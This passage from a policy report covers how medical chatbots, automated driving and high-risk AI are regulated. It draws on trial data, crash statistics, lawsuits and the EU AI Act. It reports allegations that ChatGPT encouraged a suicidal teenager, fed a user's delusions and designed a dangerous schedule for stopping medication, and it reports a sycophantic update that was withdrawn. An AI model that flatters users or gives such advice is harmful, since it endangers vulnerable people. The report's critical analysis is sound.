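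The FDA received hundreds of comments, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). Doctors' and hospitals' groups wanted the makers of generative AI medical devices to be responsible for the devices' safety and performance, arguing that the makers are best placed to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two measures of risk but asks the FDA to exclude software that is not legally a device from the scheme (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026).

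That boundary is the main question for chatbots, and Covington notes that FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* leaves it open. The paper sets no policy and does not address whether the agency would need new legal powers. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that Rick Abramson, who leads the FDA's digital health centre, has said the goal is formal guidance. The FDA took years to issue key guidance after a similar 2019 paper on AI devices.

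### The Oxford experiment with the public

Chatbots do well in medical exams, where the questions supply the relevant facts, but patients often leave those facts out. Bean and colleagues at Oxford tested what happens when ordinary people have to describe the problem themselves. They published a preprint in 2025 and the final study in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026.

heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* describes the design. The researchers recruited 1,298 people in Britain and gave them written scenarios from a set of ten, such as a sudden severe headache or chest pain in pregnancy. Participants had to judge what might be wrong and where to seek care, from treating themselves to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they liked, including a search engine.

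| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | At most 34.5% | About 43% |
| Control group | 47% | About 43% |

The models named at least one relevant condition in 65% to 73% of the conversations, compared with 94.9% when the researchers gave them the full scenario. Incomplete descriptions and the back-and-forth therefore lowered accuracy by 22 to 30 percentage points. Accuracy fell by at least another 30 points because users did not pick out the right suggestion from the model's reply. In one case, two people described a bleed around the brain in similar words, but one received advice from a model to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

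Ute Schmid of the University of Bamberg objected that the scores the models achieved "alone" are somewhat misleading, because people experienced with such systems probably wrote the queries. The objection is fair, but it supports the study's practical point, since most patients lack that experience. The control group's results matter more for policy. They show that using a chatbot did not make people choose the wrong level of care more often, but did not help them either. Even with full information, the models were wrong about the level of care almost half the time, so better communication alone would not have fixed the problem.

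All three models date from spring 2024. Current models are more accurate and probably better at asking follow-up questions, which could recover some of the first loss. The participants were also not ill. Someone in real pain might describe it better than a volunteer working from a card, or might panic and describe it worse.

### Newer and more favourable trials

Chatbots built for a narrow medical task have done better in some newer studies. *An LLM Chatbot to Facilitate Primary-to-Specialist Care Transitions* (Tao et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 2,069 patients in China. Patients who talked to a chatbot before seeing a specialist had consultations that were about 29% shorter, and doctors found the chatbot's summaries useful. Shorter visits help crowded hospitals, but the trial does not show that patients can safely decide alone whether to go to hospital.

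Google tested its diagnostic chatbot AMIE on 100 patients at a Boston clinic before their appointments. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and the doctors watching the conversations never had to stop one for safety reasons. The study had no comparison group, and with only 100 conversations, the true rate of such stops could still be about 3%.

The evidence is also favourable for Therabot, a mental-health chatbot. In a randomised trial, Heinz and colleagues (2025) found that symptoms of depression fell by an average of 51% among users, much more than in a waiting-list group. However, staff monitored the conversations and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate answer. Few people who confide in a general chatbot have this kind of monitoring.

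A test of ChatGPT Health was less encouraging. *ChatGPT Health Performance in a Structured Test of Triage Recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2026) tested it on 60 written cases, each in 16 variations. ChatGPT Health handled obvious emergencies such as strokes well, but recommended too little urgency in 52% of the cases that doctors considered emergencies. OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product. Real users can add details over several messages, although the Oxford experiment suggests they may leave out important ones. Repeating that experiment with current models would be more informative than either side's argument.

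### What OpenAI promised and disclosed about suicide

People also use general chatbots for conversations that resemble therapy. At an FDA advisory meeting in November 2025, the researcher William Agnew cited a study in which nearly a quarter of people who used language models had used one for mental health. The gap in device law is the same as when someone asks a chatbot about a headache, because developers do not sell these chatbots as treatment.

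OpenAI said in August 2025 that since early 2023 it had trained its models not to give self-harm instructions and to respond with supportive language. Its policies also prohibited using its services to promote suicide. Users had no figures on how often these safeguards failed.

In the same statement, *Helping People When They Need It Most*, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations because parts of the model's safety training may degrade. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that breaks the rules. This is a serious weakness because the people most attached to a chatbot are likely to have the longest conversations with it.

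In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It had about 800 million weekly users, so this was about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI also reported that a new version of GPT-5 gave acceptable answers in 91% of difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77% for the earlier version. It reported over 95% reliability in long conversations.

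OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty, so these figures do not imply that ChatGPT fails 9% of suicidal users. The company also ran the tests itself and defined what counted as an acceptable answer. The clinicians it consulted agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Still, OpenAI disclosed more here than any law required, and outsiders would otherwise have had no estimate.

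### The lawsuits and what courts have decided

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with him and encouraged him, and that OpenAI knew of the danger. *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, by Thubron, reports that OpenAI denied causing his death and blamed his misuse of the product. The company argued that he had broken its terms, which prohibit asking for advice about self-harm, and that he had been suicidal since before he began using ChatGPT. The full conversations are under seal.

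People who are already thinking about suicide are the most likely to break a rule against asking about it. A court would have to decide whether breaking the rule excuses the company, and the Raine case has apparently not reached a verdict.

Megan Garcia had filed an earlier case in Florida in October 2024, after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had become attached to a character on Character.AI. In May 2025, a federal judge let most of her claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The judge did not find that the chatbot caused Setzer's death. In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google, which had licensed Character Technologies' technology, settled with Garcia and with families in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms are confidential, and the settlements establish neither fault nor a safety standard.

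More suits against OpenAI have followed, including these:

- The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg alleges that ChatGPT fed the delusions that led him to kill his mother and himself. In April 2026, a federal judge let the case continue alongside one brought for his mother's estate, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The ruling was about whether both cases could run at once, not about whether the allegations are true.
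- The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). If that is proved, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that ChatGPT gives only general information.
- The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026, allege that he asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days earlier and that it alerted nobody. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that they want restrictions on children's access until someone independent has verified that it is safe.

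Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the Habib family, filed two other suits the same week. A court has grouped the case of Soelberg's mother with a dozen others against OpenAI in California. The plaintiffs mostly rely on product liability and consumer law, which do not require them to show that ChatGPT is a medical device.

### What came before each safeguard

| Change | Date | What came shortly before |
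|---|---|---|
| Character.AI adds a pop-up that directs users to a suicide helpline | October 2024 | The Garcia lawsuit, filed the same day |
| Character.AI introduces a separate model for teenagers | December 2024 | A second lawsuit, filed days earlier |
| OpenAI withdraws an update that made ChatGPT too flattering | April 2025 | Public complaints from users |
| OpenAI adds reminders to take breaks | August 2025 | Press reports about users' delusions |
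| OpenAI announces parental controls, which it launches a month later | August 2025 | The Raine lawsuit and press coverage of it |
| OpenAI announces that ChatGPT will not discuss suicide with users under 18 | September 2025 | The lawsuit, and a Senate hearing the same day at which Raine's father spoke |
| Character.AI announces an end to open-ended chats for under-18s | October 2025 | Lawsuits, a federal inquiry, a new California law and a Senate bill |

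The companies made their general promises before any of the changes in the table. Publicity or a lawsuit usually came just before the specific safeguard, and their effects are hard to separate because newspapers covered the suits as soon as families filed them. The companies may also have been working on some of these features already. A pop-up is quick to build, but parental controls take longer. OpenAI could hardly have designed them in the few days after the Raine suit, so the suit may mainly have affected when it announced them.

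Most of the early changes came before legislation. California's law on companion chatbots, signed in October 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and lets people sue if a violation injures them. Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for minors went further than the law required. The governor had vetoed a stricter bill on children's use of chatbots the same day he signed this one, so the company may have been trying to prevent tougher rules. The statute still matters because a company cannot lawfully drop the protocol when press coverage fades. OpenAI had relaxed some of its own mental-health restrictions within weeks of tightening them, saying that it had reduced the serious risks.

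No one knows whether the safeguards have prevented deaths. Mathias Habib died months after OpenAI introduced parental controls, but those controls alert parents only if they have linked their account to their child's. If what his family says is accurate, the controls, which depend on parents knowing about them, did not protect him.

Counting suicides among ChatGPT users would not settle the question either. About nine people in every 100,000 die by suicide each year worldwide. At that rate, about 72,000 of 800 million users would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect. If a chatbot prevented 1,000 deaths and contributed to 500, 500 families would have good reason to sue, but court records would not show the people it had helped. From July 2027, California will require operators to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. The reports will not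 show what users did after the referral.

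## Automated driving: voluntary safety reports and compulsory crash reports

Compulsory reporting started earlier for self-driving cars than for chatbots. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator, has required developers to report crashes since 2021. For four years before that, it only invited them to describe their safety work. Driving is therefore one of the few fields in which outsiders can compare what companies chose to publish with what a regulator made them disclose.

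The rules depend on who is supposed to watch the road. SAE International, an engineering association, sorts cars by level of automation. With driver assistance (Level 2), the car steers and controls its speed, but a person remains the driver and must supervise it constantly, as a human on the loop. With automated driving (Levels 3 to 5), the system does all the driving while it is on. At Level 3, a person must still take over when the car asks. A Level 4 car doesn't need a person to take over, but it drives itself only in certain places or conditions, such as the mapped part of a city. Tesla's Autopilot is Level 2, and Waymo's robotaxis are Level 4.

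### The self-assessments of 2017

In September 2017, NHTSA took what it called a "nonregulatory approach" to automated driving. Its *Automated Driving Systems* invited companies to publish a voluntary safety self-assessment covering 12 subjects, including where the system can drive, how it detects objects, how it responds to failures, and how well the car protects people in a crash. NHTSA did not approve the reports, and companies did not have to delay testing or selling their systems, as Mobility Engineering's *U.S. Dept. of Transportation Issues New Autonomous-Vehicle Guidelines* noted at the time.

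NHTSA asked for less in this guidance than in the version it replaced. In *NHTSA Releases Improved Federal Automated Driving System Guidance*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which favours free markets, welcomed the removal of privacy, ethics, and registration and certification from the list. It argued that other authorities should handle privacy, registration and certification, and that nobody agreed on the right ethical framework.

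The larger omission was that none of the 12 subjects required a count of crashes or miles driven. NHTSA's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment Template* suggested that companies provide summary information, so a developer could write that it had tested its cars extensively in simulation without saying how many tests it ran or how many the software failed.

Slides from 2019 on NIST's website list reports by Waymo, Uber, Zoox and the truck developer TuSimple, among others. According to the slides, the reports gave the public some view of the industry's work but varied in detail. NHTSA, which estimates the number of responses for paperwork purposes, later lowered its estimate from 60 to 20 in 2021 (OMB.report's *Automated Driving Systems 2.0* (2021)) and to 4 in 2025 (OMB.report's *Automated Driving Systems 2.0* (2025)). These are forecasts, not counts of published reports, but they suggest that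 the invitation to report had lost most of its appeal.

Uber published its first self-assessment in November 2018, eight months after one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and the safety driver had been looking at her phone. In 2019 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents and has no power to make rules, recommended that NHTSA require the self-assessments and evaluate them, but NHTSA kept them voluntary.

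### What companies have had to report since 2021

In June 2021, NHTSA ordered manufacturers and operators of Level 2 to Level 5 vehicles to report crashes (CollisionWeek, *NHTSA Orders Crash Reporting for ADAS and Automated Driving System Equipped Vehicles*, 2021). The law firm Ballard Spahr (2023) explains that the agency had previously received limited and inconsistent notice of such crashes. Companies that did not comply risked a civil penalty of up to about $23,000 a day for each violation.

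For driver assistance, the order covered the more serious crashes, such as those that killed someone, sent someone to hospital or involved a pedestrian. The company had to report such a crash if the system had been on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Without the 30-second window, a company could have left out a crash in which the system switched itself off a second before impact. For automated driving, the order covered almost any crash on a public road, including minor ones.

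NHTSA published its first figures in June 2022. In about ten months, companies had reported 392 crashes involving driver assistance, 273 of them in Teslas, and 130 involving automated driving. No self-assessment had contained comparable figures. The figures did not prove that Tesla's system was the most dangerous, because Teslas send crash data to the company automatically and many rivals' cars do not, and because NHTSA did not ask how many miles each company's cars had driven.

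The order also gave NHTSA a way to punish a misleading report. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet underneath it as it pulled over. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. In 2024 the company agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and accepted a $500,000 fine to resolve a criminal charge over a false report. California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December. The duty to report did not prevent the omission, but leaving the same fact out of a voluntary self-assessment would not have broken any reporting rule.

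Independent researchers can use the reports too. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) assembles 2,450 automated-vehicle crashes from the federal files and compares those from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-recorded crashes. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars ran into another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle ran into them. For human drivers the two numbers are equal, since every such crash has one driver who hits and one who is hit.

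This method compares kinds of crash, so it cannot show whether driverless cars crash more or less often. It also relies on an AI model to classify the companies' written descriptions, and the model correctly classified 74% of the crashes it could be checked on. Jang found that such mistakes could not explain why single-vehicle crashes were also rarer than expected. The finding on turns is less secure.

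The same study found weaknesses in the reports. Companies write the descriptions themselves, and in at least 18 of 241 crashes where they recorded an injury elsewhere on the form, the description omitted it. Companies also fill in the form differently. Waymo enters "none" for the driver of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator. A researcher who counted only crashes marked "none" between 2021 and 2024 would find 455 involving Waymo and one involving any other company.

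NHTSA relaxed the order, effective 16 June 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report a serious crash, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), and they no longer have to report an automated vehicle's crash that causes less than $1,000 of damage and meets none of the other conditions. Nor do they have to report a crash in a car with driver assistance merely because the car was towed. NHTSA also stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash (FleetOwner, *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations*, 2025). Removing duplicates improves the data. Under the new thresholds, NHTSA will lose little information on injuries but will see fewer of the minor crashes that might reveal a fault before it hurts someone.

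Mondaq reported in 2025 that the order would expire in April 2026 and that NHTSA planned to make it permanent through a rule. Jang's data run to August 2026, so companies were still filing after April.

### Autopilot and the instruction to stay attentive

Tesla's manual told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over at any moment. The car checked for hands by sensing a slight turning force on the wheel, but some drivers defeated the check by hanging a weight on the wheel. The manual also said that Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps the car in its lane, was meant for highways without junctions, but the software let drivers switch it on elsewhere.

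In August 2021, NHTSA began investigating why Teslas on Autopilot kept hitting parked emergency vehicles. It reviewed 956 crashes and published its findings in April 2024. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to react to. Those crashes killed 14 people and injured 49. NHTSA had detailed data on 109 crashes, and in 59 of these the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds before impact. A car at 60 miles an hour covers 440 feet in that time, which is more distance than it needs to stop.

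NHTSA concluded that Tesla's checks on drivers' attention were too weak for a system that let them do so little. Its investigators treated misuse as foreseeable, so the instruction in the manual did not settle whether the car was defective. They also found that Tesla did not learn of every crash, because it mostly received data when an airbag or similar device had gone off, which happens in only about 18% of police-reported crashes. The number of crashes reported under the 2021 order is therefore a minimum.

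In December 2023, Tesla recalled more than two million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States with Autopilot. It disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but released a software update with more prominent warnings, extra checks when drivers used Autosteer away from highways, and a temporary suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings. The update did not limit Autosteer to the roads it was meant for.

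Four months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. The agency had identified 20 crashes in updated cars, and it noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could turn it off again. An update that halved the crash rate would still leave some crashes, so the 20 crashes alone do not show that this one failed. To measure the update's effect, NHTSA would need to know how many miles people drove on Autopilot before and after it. The inquiry was still open in October 2025.

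A jury had meanwhile considered an older crash. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in the Florida Keys when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame, partly because he had his foot on the accelerator, which stopped the car from braking.

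In August 2025, the federal jury in Miami put 33% of the blame on Tesla and the rest on McGee. It ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. In their answer to Tesla's appeal, the Benavides estate and Angulo argue that the jury heard enough evidence to find that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley (2026), in *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).

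The verdict is not final. In November 2026, Tesla was still urging the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, to throw it out, arguing that the driver's recklessness had caused the crash (Curley (2026), in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia support Tesla and want the court at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese summary of an Electrek report. If the court counted only Tesla's $43 million share of the compensation, the limit would be about $130 million.

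Business groups led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce told the court that the verdict could stifle innovation (Kang (2026), in *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied that liability encourages companies to make safer products (Curley (2026), in *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Both sides have a stake in the outcome. The lawyers have the better argument here, because Tesla could have reduced its risk by making the software follow the manual and refuse to engage on a road with junctions. The verdict would be more worrying for innovation if Tesla had had no practical way to prevent the misuse.

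### Waymo's safety record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, has done far better than US rules require. No federal standard specifies how well an automated system must drive. Waymo decides for itself when a version of its software is safe enough to release, and sets out the evidence in a document called a safety case.

In 2025, Kusano and other Waymo researchers published a study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* comparing Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with those of human drivers. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, the cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers, and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The table gives Waymo's latest figures, and the counts in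 the first three rows are calculated from its percentages.

| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers over the same distance | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| An airbag going off in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| An injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| An injured cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| An injured motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

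The counts include crashes that were not Waymo's fault. Three serious crashes is a small number and may be low by chance, but even nine would be a reduction of about 84%.

The comparison group is everyone who drives a passenger vehicle on ordinary streets in the same areas. Waymo gives more weight to the human crash rate in the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury-crash rate, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. This second adjustment favours Waymo. Without it, the human rate would fall from 3.77 crashes per million miles to about 2.56, but Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower.

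In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund, made its own comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* counted 64 crashes serious enough for a police report in about 50 million driverless miles. That rate was 68% lower than the rate for human drivers in the same places. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure. IIHS has some connection to Waymo, whose website lists the institute's chief research officer under its research partners, but IIHS classified the federal reports itself.

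Results differed by city. Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than human drivers' in Austin, though on few miles, and only 35% lower in San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. Both San Francisco figures may be right because they measure different kinds of crash over different periods, but a single percentage is unclear unless it is identified.

The institute could check Waymo's claim because Waymo voluntarily discloses its mileage as well as reporting its crashes. All operators must report crashes, but Jacobs points out in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that they do not have to disclose their mileage. If an operator reported 64 crashes but kept its mileage secret, nobody outside the company could tell whether its cars had driven five million miles or 50 million. NHTSA could fix this by adding a line for mileage to its crash report form.

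California already collects mileage, which made an earlier comparison of crash rates possible. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that in San Francisco, Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often than human ride-hail drivers, while Cruise's crashed significantly more often. Cruise had driven only about 750,000 driverless miles, but the result is a good reason not to assume that driverless cars in general are as safe as Waymo's. Readers could hardly have predicted this difference from the voluntary self-assessments that Waymo and General Motors, Cruise's parent company, had published in 2018 or earlier.

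### How far the comparison can be trusted

Critics object that the average human driver is a low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or texting. Waymo replies that nobody records how many miles sober and attentive people drive, so no one can calculate their crash rate directly. If their rate of injury crashes were half the average, Waymo's would still be about 64% lower than theirs.

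Differences in the roads used may also affect the comparison with human drivers. Jacobs reports that half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles an hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo's weighting by district corrects for some of this difference, but not for cars taking a quiet street instead of a fast one in the same neighbourhood.

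About half of the driverless cars in crashes had no one inside, so there were fewer people to hurt. Jang found that among the more serious crashes, someone was injured in 66% of those involving human drivers and 28% of those involving driverless cars, or 44% when only driverless cars with passengers were counted. So part of the reduction in injury crashes comes from empty cars rather than better driving. The low number of pedestrians and cyclists injured by Waymo's cars is probably the best evidence that they drive well, because empty cars can't explain it.

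Waymo also claims that at least 841 people avoided injuries because of its cars (Waymo, September 2026). This assumes that every mile its cars drove replaced a mile of average human driving, although robotaxis also drive empty between passengers, and some passengers would otherwise have taken a bus. If a robotaxi drives 1.5 miles for every mile of private driving it replaces, a reduction of 82% per mile becomes one of 73% per trip, which would still be a large benefit.

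The record does not yet show that Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. Under the formula Kalra and Paddock used, a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is below the American average of the time, 1.09 per 100 million miles. Waymo has driven nearly that far, but its cars have been in fatal crashes. In January 2025, for instance, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. The Waymo was not at fault, but excluding such crashes from Waymo's total would require excluding similar ones from the human total.

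Driverless cars can cause harm without crashing. In July 2026, NHTSA wrote to their developers about a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency services. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that the cars had driven into active emergency scenes and blocked ambulances and firefighters. Neither the crash reports nor Waymo's comparison would include a patient who died because a driverless car delayed her ambulance.

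### Approval before sale under the UN rules

The United States generally lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA acts if it later finds a defect. Japan and most of Europe require a government authority to approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. They share many of their technical rules through a UN forum in Geneva, which adopted its first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026.

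WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists the main duties. A manufacturer must:

- run a safety management system that auditors examine, covering the whole life of the automated system
- show that its simulations and other tests are credible, and that the system poses no unreasonable risk
- monitor and report how the vehicles perform after sale
- fit equipment that records safety data.

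The 2017 self-assessments covered some of the same subjects, but under the UN rules someone outside the company judges the evidence and can refuse approval. "No unreasonable risk" is much vaguer than aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. According to WAM, the system must also drive at least as well as a competent human driver. This is a stricter comparison than in Waymo's published figures, because a competent driver is not drunk or texting. Waymo uses a model of an attentive, sober driver in its internal tests, and might well meet this requirement.

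The forum adopted the same rules under two agreements with different effects. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that under the 1958 agreement, a car approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, China and Canada voted for the rules but belong only to the 1998 agreement, which does not provide for this. Each has to put the rules into its own law before they bind any company there. China's industry ministry is building on the UN text to prepare mandatory standards for Level 3 and Level 4 systems (Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026)). Reports differ on when the rules take effect. WAM expected this about a month after the vote, while an official of the forum's working group told AFP, in a report carried by the Korea Herald, that it would be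 in January 2027.

American policy has moved more slowly towards standards. Two days after the vote in Geneva, NHTSA withdrew its proposal for AV STEP, a voluntary programme of evaluation and disclosure for automated vehicles (Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026)). In July it announced a three-year, $5 million project to gather data for the first national performance standards. It also exempted the robotaxi company Zoox from parts of eight safety standards so that Zoox could sell rides in its purpose-built cars. The exemption lets NHTSA set operating conditions and update them as the technology matures (Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026)). For Zoox, at least, this is closer to approval in advance. The transport secretary, Sean Duffy, has also asked Congress to make safety management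 systems mandatory.

Requiring approval before sale does harm if it delays a car that is safer than the drivers it replaces. At human crash rates, Waymo's 271 million miles would have involved about 840 more injury crashes. But a regulator that had waited for evidence might have kept Cruise off the road, and in 2022 neither company had enough driverless miles to tell them apart by their injury records. The regulator would have had to rely on audits and tests, which the UN rules also require of new entrants.

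The new UN rules do not cover driver assistance. A separate UN regulation, in force since September 2024, covers newer Level 2 systems and requires the car to monitor whether the driver is paying attention. The United States has no equivalent standard, so Tesla designs its own attention checks, and NHTSA can object only after the cars are on the road.

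## The EU AI Act and US state laws that turn statements into duties

Few AI products need official approval before sale, as driverless cars do under the UN rules. But legislators have turned developers' general statements into legal duties in two other ways. The EU AI Act sets the duties itself, so a company that sells software for hiring or medicine must manage the software's risks even if it never promised to. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a frontier framework and follow it, but they decide most of what goes into it.

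### What the EU Act adds to a company's principles

Under the Act, a system is generally high-risk if it is meant for certain uses in eight areas, including employment, credit, policing and migration. It is also high-risk if it is a product that EU law already requires an outside body to check, such as a medical device, or a safety component of such a product. The main duties fall on the provider, usually the company that develops the system. The table compares three of these duties with typical company statements.

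| Subject | Typical company statement | Provider's duty under the Act | What the Act leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | AI should be safe by design | Article 9: identify foreseeable risks, including from misuse, reduce them, and test the system against limits set in advance | How much remaining risk is acceptable |
| Bias | Customers must not discriminate | Article 10: use sufficiently representative data, look for likely biases and take appropriate measures against them | The largest permitted error-rate gap |
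| Human control | A person must review important decisions | Article 14: design the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it | How long a review should take, or how many errors it should catch |

Article 9 makes it harder for a developer to adjust its standard to fit the results. Suppose the developer of the brain-scan software sets a limit of one missed bleed in 1,000 and then finds that the software misses four. The developer could still argue that four is acceptable, but it would have to justify that claim in records that an authority can demand.

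Article 10 requires developers to address bias but doesn't say how much is acceptable. If the same software errs 0.5% of the time for most patients and 5.5% of the time for everyone else, the developer must look for the cause and take "appropriate" measures. Reducing the higher rate to 3% may or may not be enough. The Act also lets developers use sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions, which removes a common excuse for not measuring the gap.

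Developers' usage policies make the customer responsible for human review, whereas the EU AI Act divides the duty between developer and customer. The developer has to build a system that people can oversee effectively, and Article 14 mentions automation bias. The customer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the hospital with the heart-valve software were in Lyon, an inspector looking into the cardiologist's six-second approvals could ask the developer why its screen encouraged her to approve a refusal without opening the patient's record, and the hospital why she had 40 cases to finish before her clinic.

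The Act requires human oversight to suit the system's risks and autonomy, so it doesn't always require a human in the loop. It gives the patient few rights. He can complain to the authority and, for decisions in most of the eight areas, ask for an explanation, but he would have to seek compensation under other laws. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposal that would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI.

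### Who checks a high-risk system

In seven of the eight high-risk areas, the provider assesses its own system, writes the technical file, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. In the eighth, biometrics, which includes face recognition, a provider may assess its own system only if it has fully applied official technical standards. Otherwise, an outside body must assess it. Medical devices follow the procedure in their own law, under which an outside body checks all but the lowest-risk products.

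So a company can sell software for rejecting job applicants without anyone else having tested it. A provider may also decide that its product isn't high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but not if the software profiles people.

Self-assessment under the Act is still stronger than a voluntary commitment. National authorities can demand the company's technical documentation, test the system and order the company to correct or withdraw it. Fines for breaching the duties on high-risk systems can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. But an authority has to find the problem first, and it may have a handful of inspectors for thousands of products.

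Technical standards are supposed to make terms such as "appropriate" more precise. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's official journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. The European standards bodies missed their original target of April 2025. That October, they released the first draft, on quality management, for public comment and adopted emergency measures to finish the main standards by the end of 2026. Companies' engineers do much of the drafting, because they have the expertise and their employers pay for their time.

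### The delay and the military exclusion

The high-risk duties were due to apply to the eight areas in August 2026 and to regulated products a year later. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, mainly because the standards were not ready. The law that followed in July 2026 moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for the eight areas and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

There was a reasonable case for the delay, since a small company can't easily follow an unfinished standard. But the delay postpones protection by 12 to 16 months and gives developers more time to put systems on sale before the duties begin. Those systems are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by a later deadline. A developer can therefore sell hiring software in November 2027 and leave it largely unchanged for years without meeting Articles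 9, 10 or 14.

The Act doesn't apply to systems that people use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company makes them. EU governments regard national security as their own responsibility, and the Act's preamble describes international law as the better framework for weapons. The commander who sends out 50 drones would therefore have no duties under Article 14. If a police force later used the drones' recognition software to find suspects, the exclusion would no longer apply.

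### What SB 53 makes a developer write down

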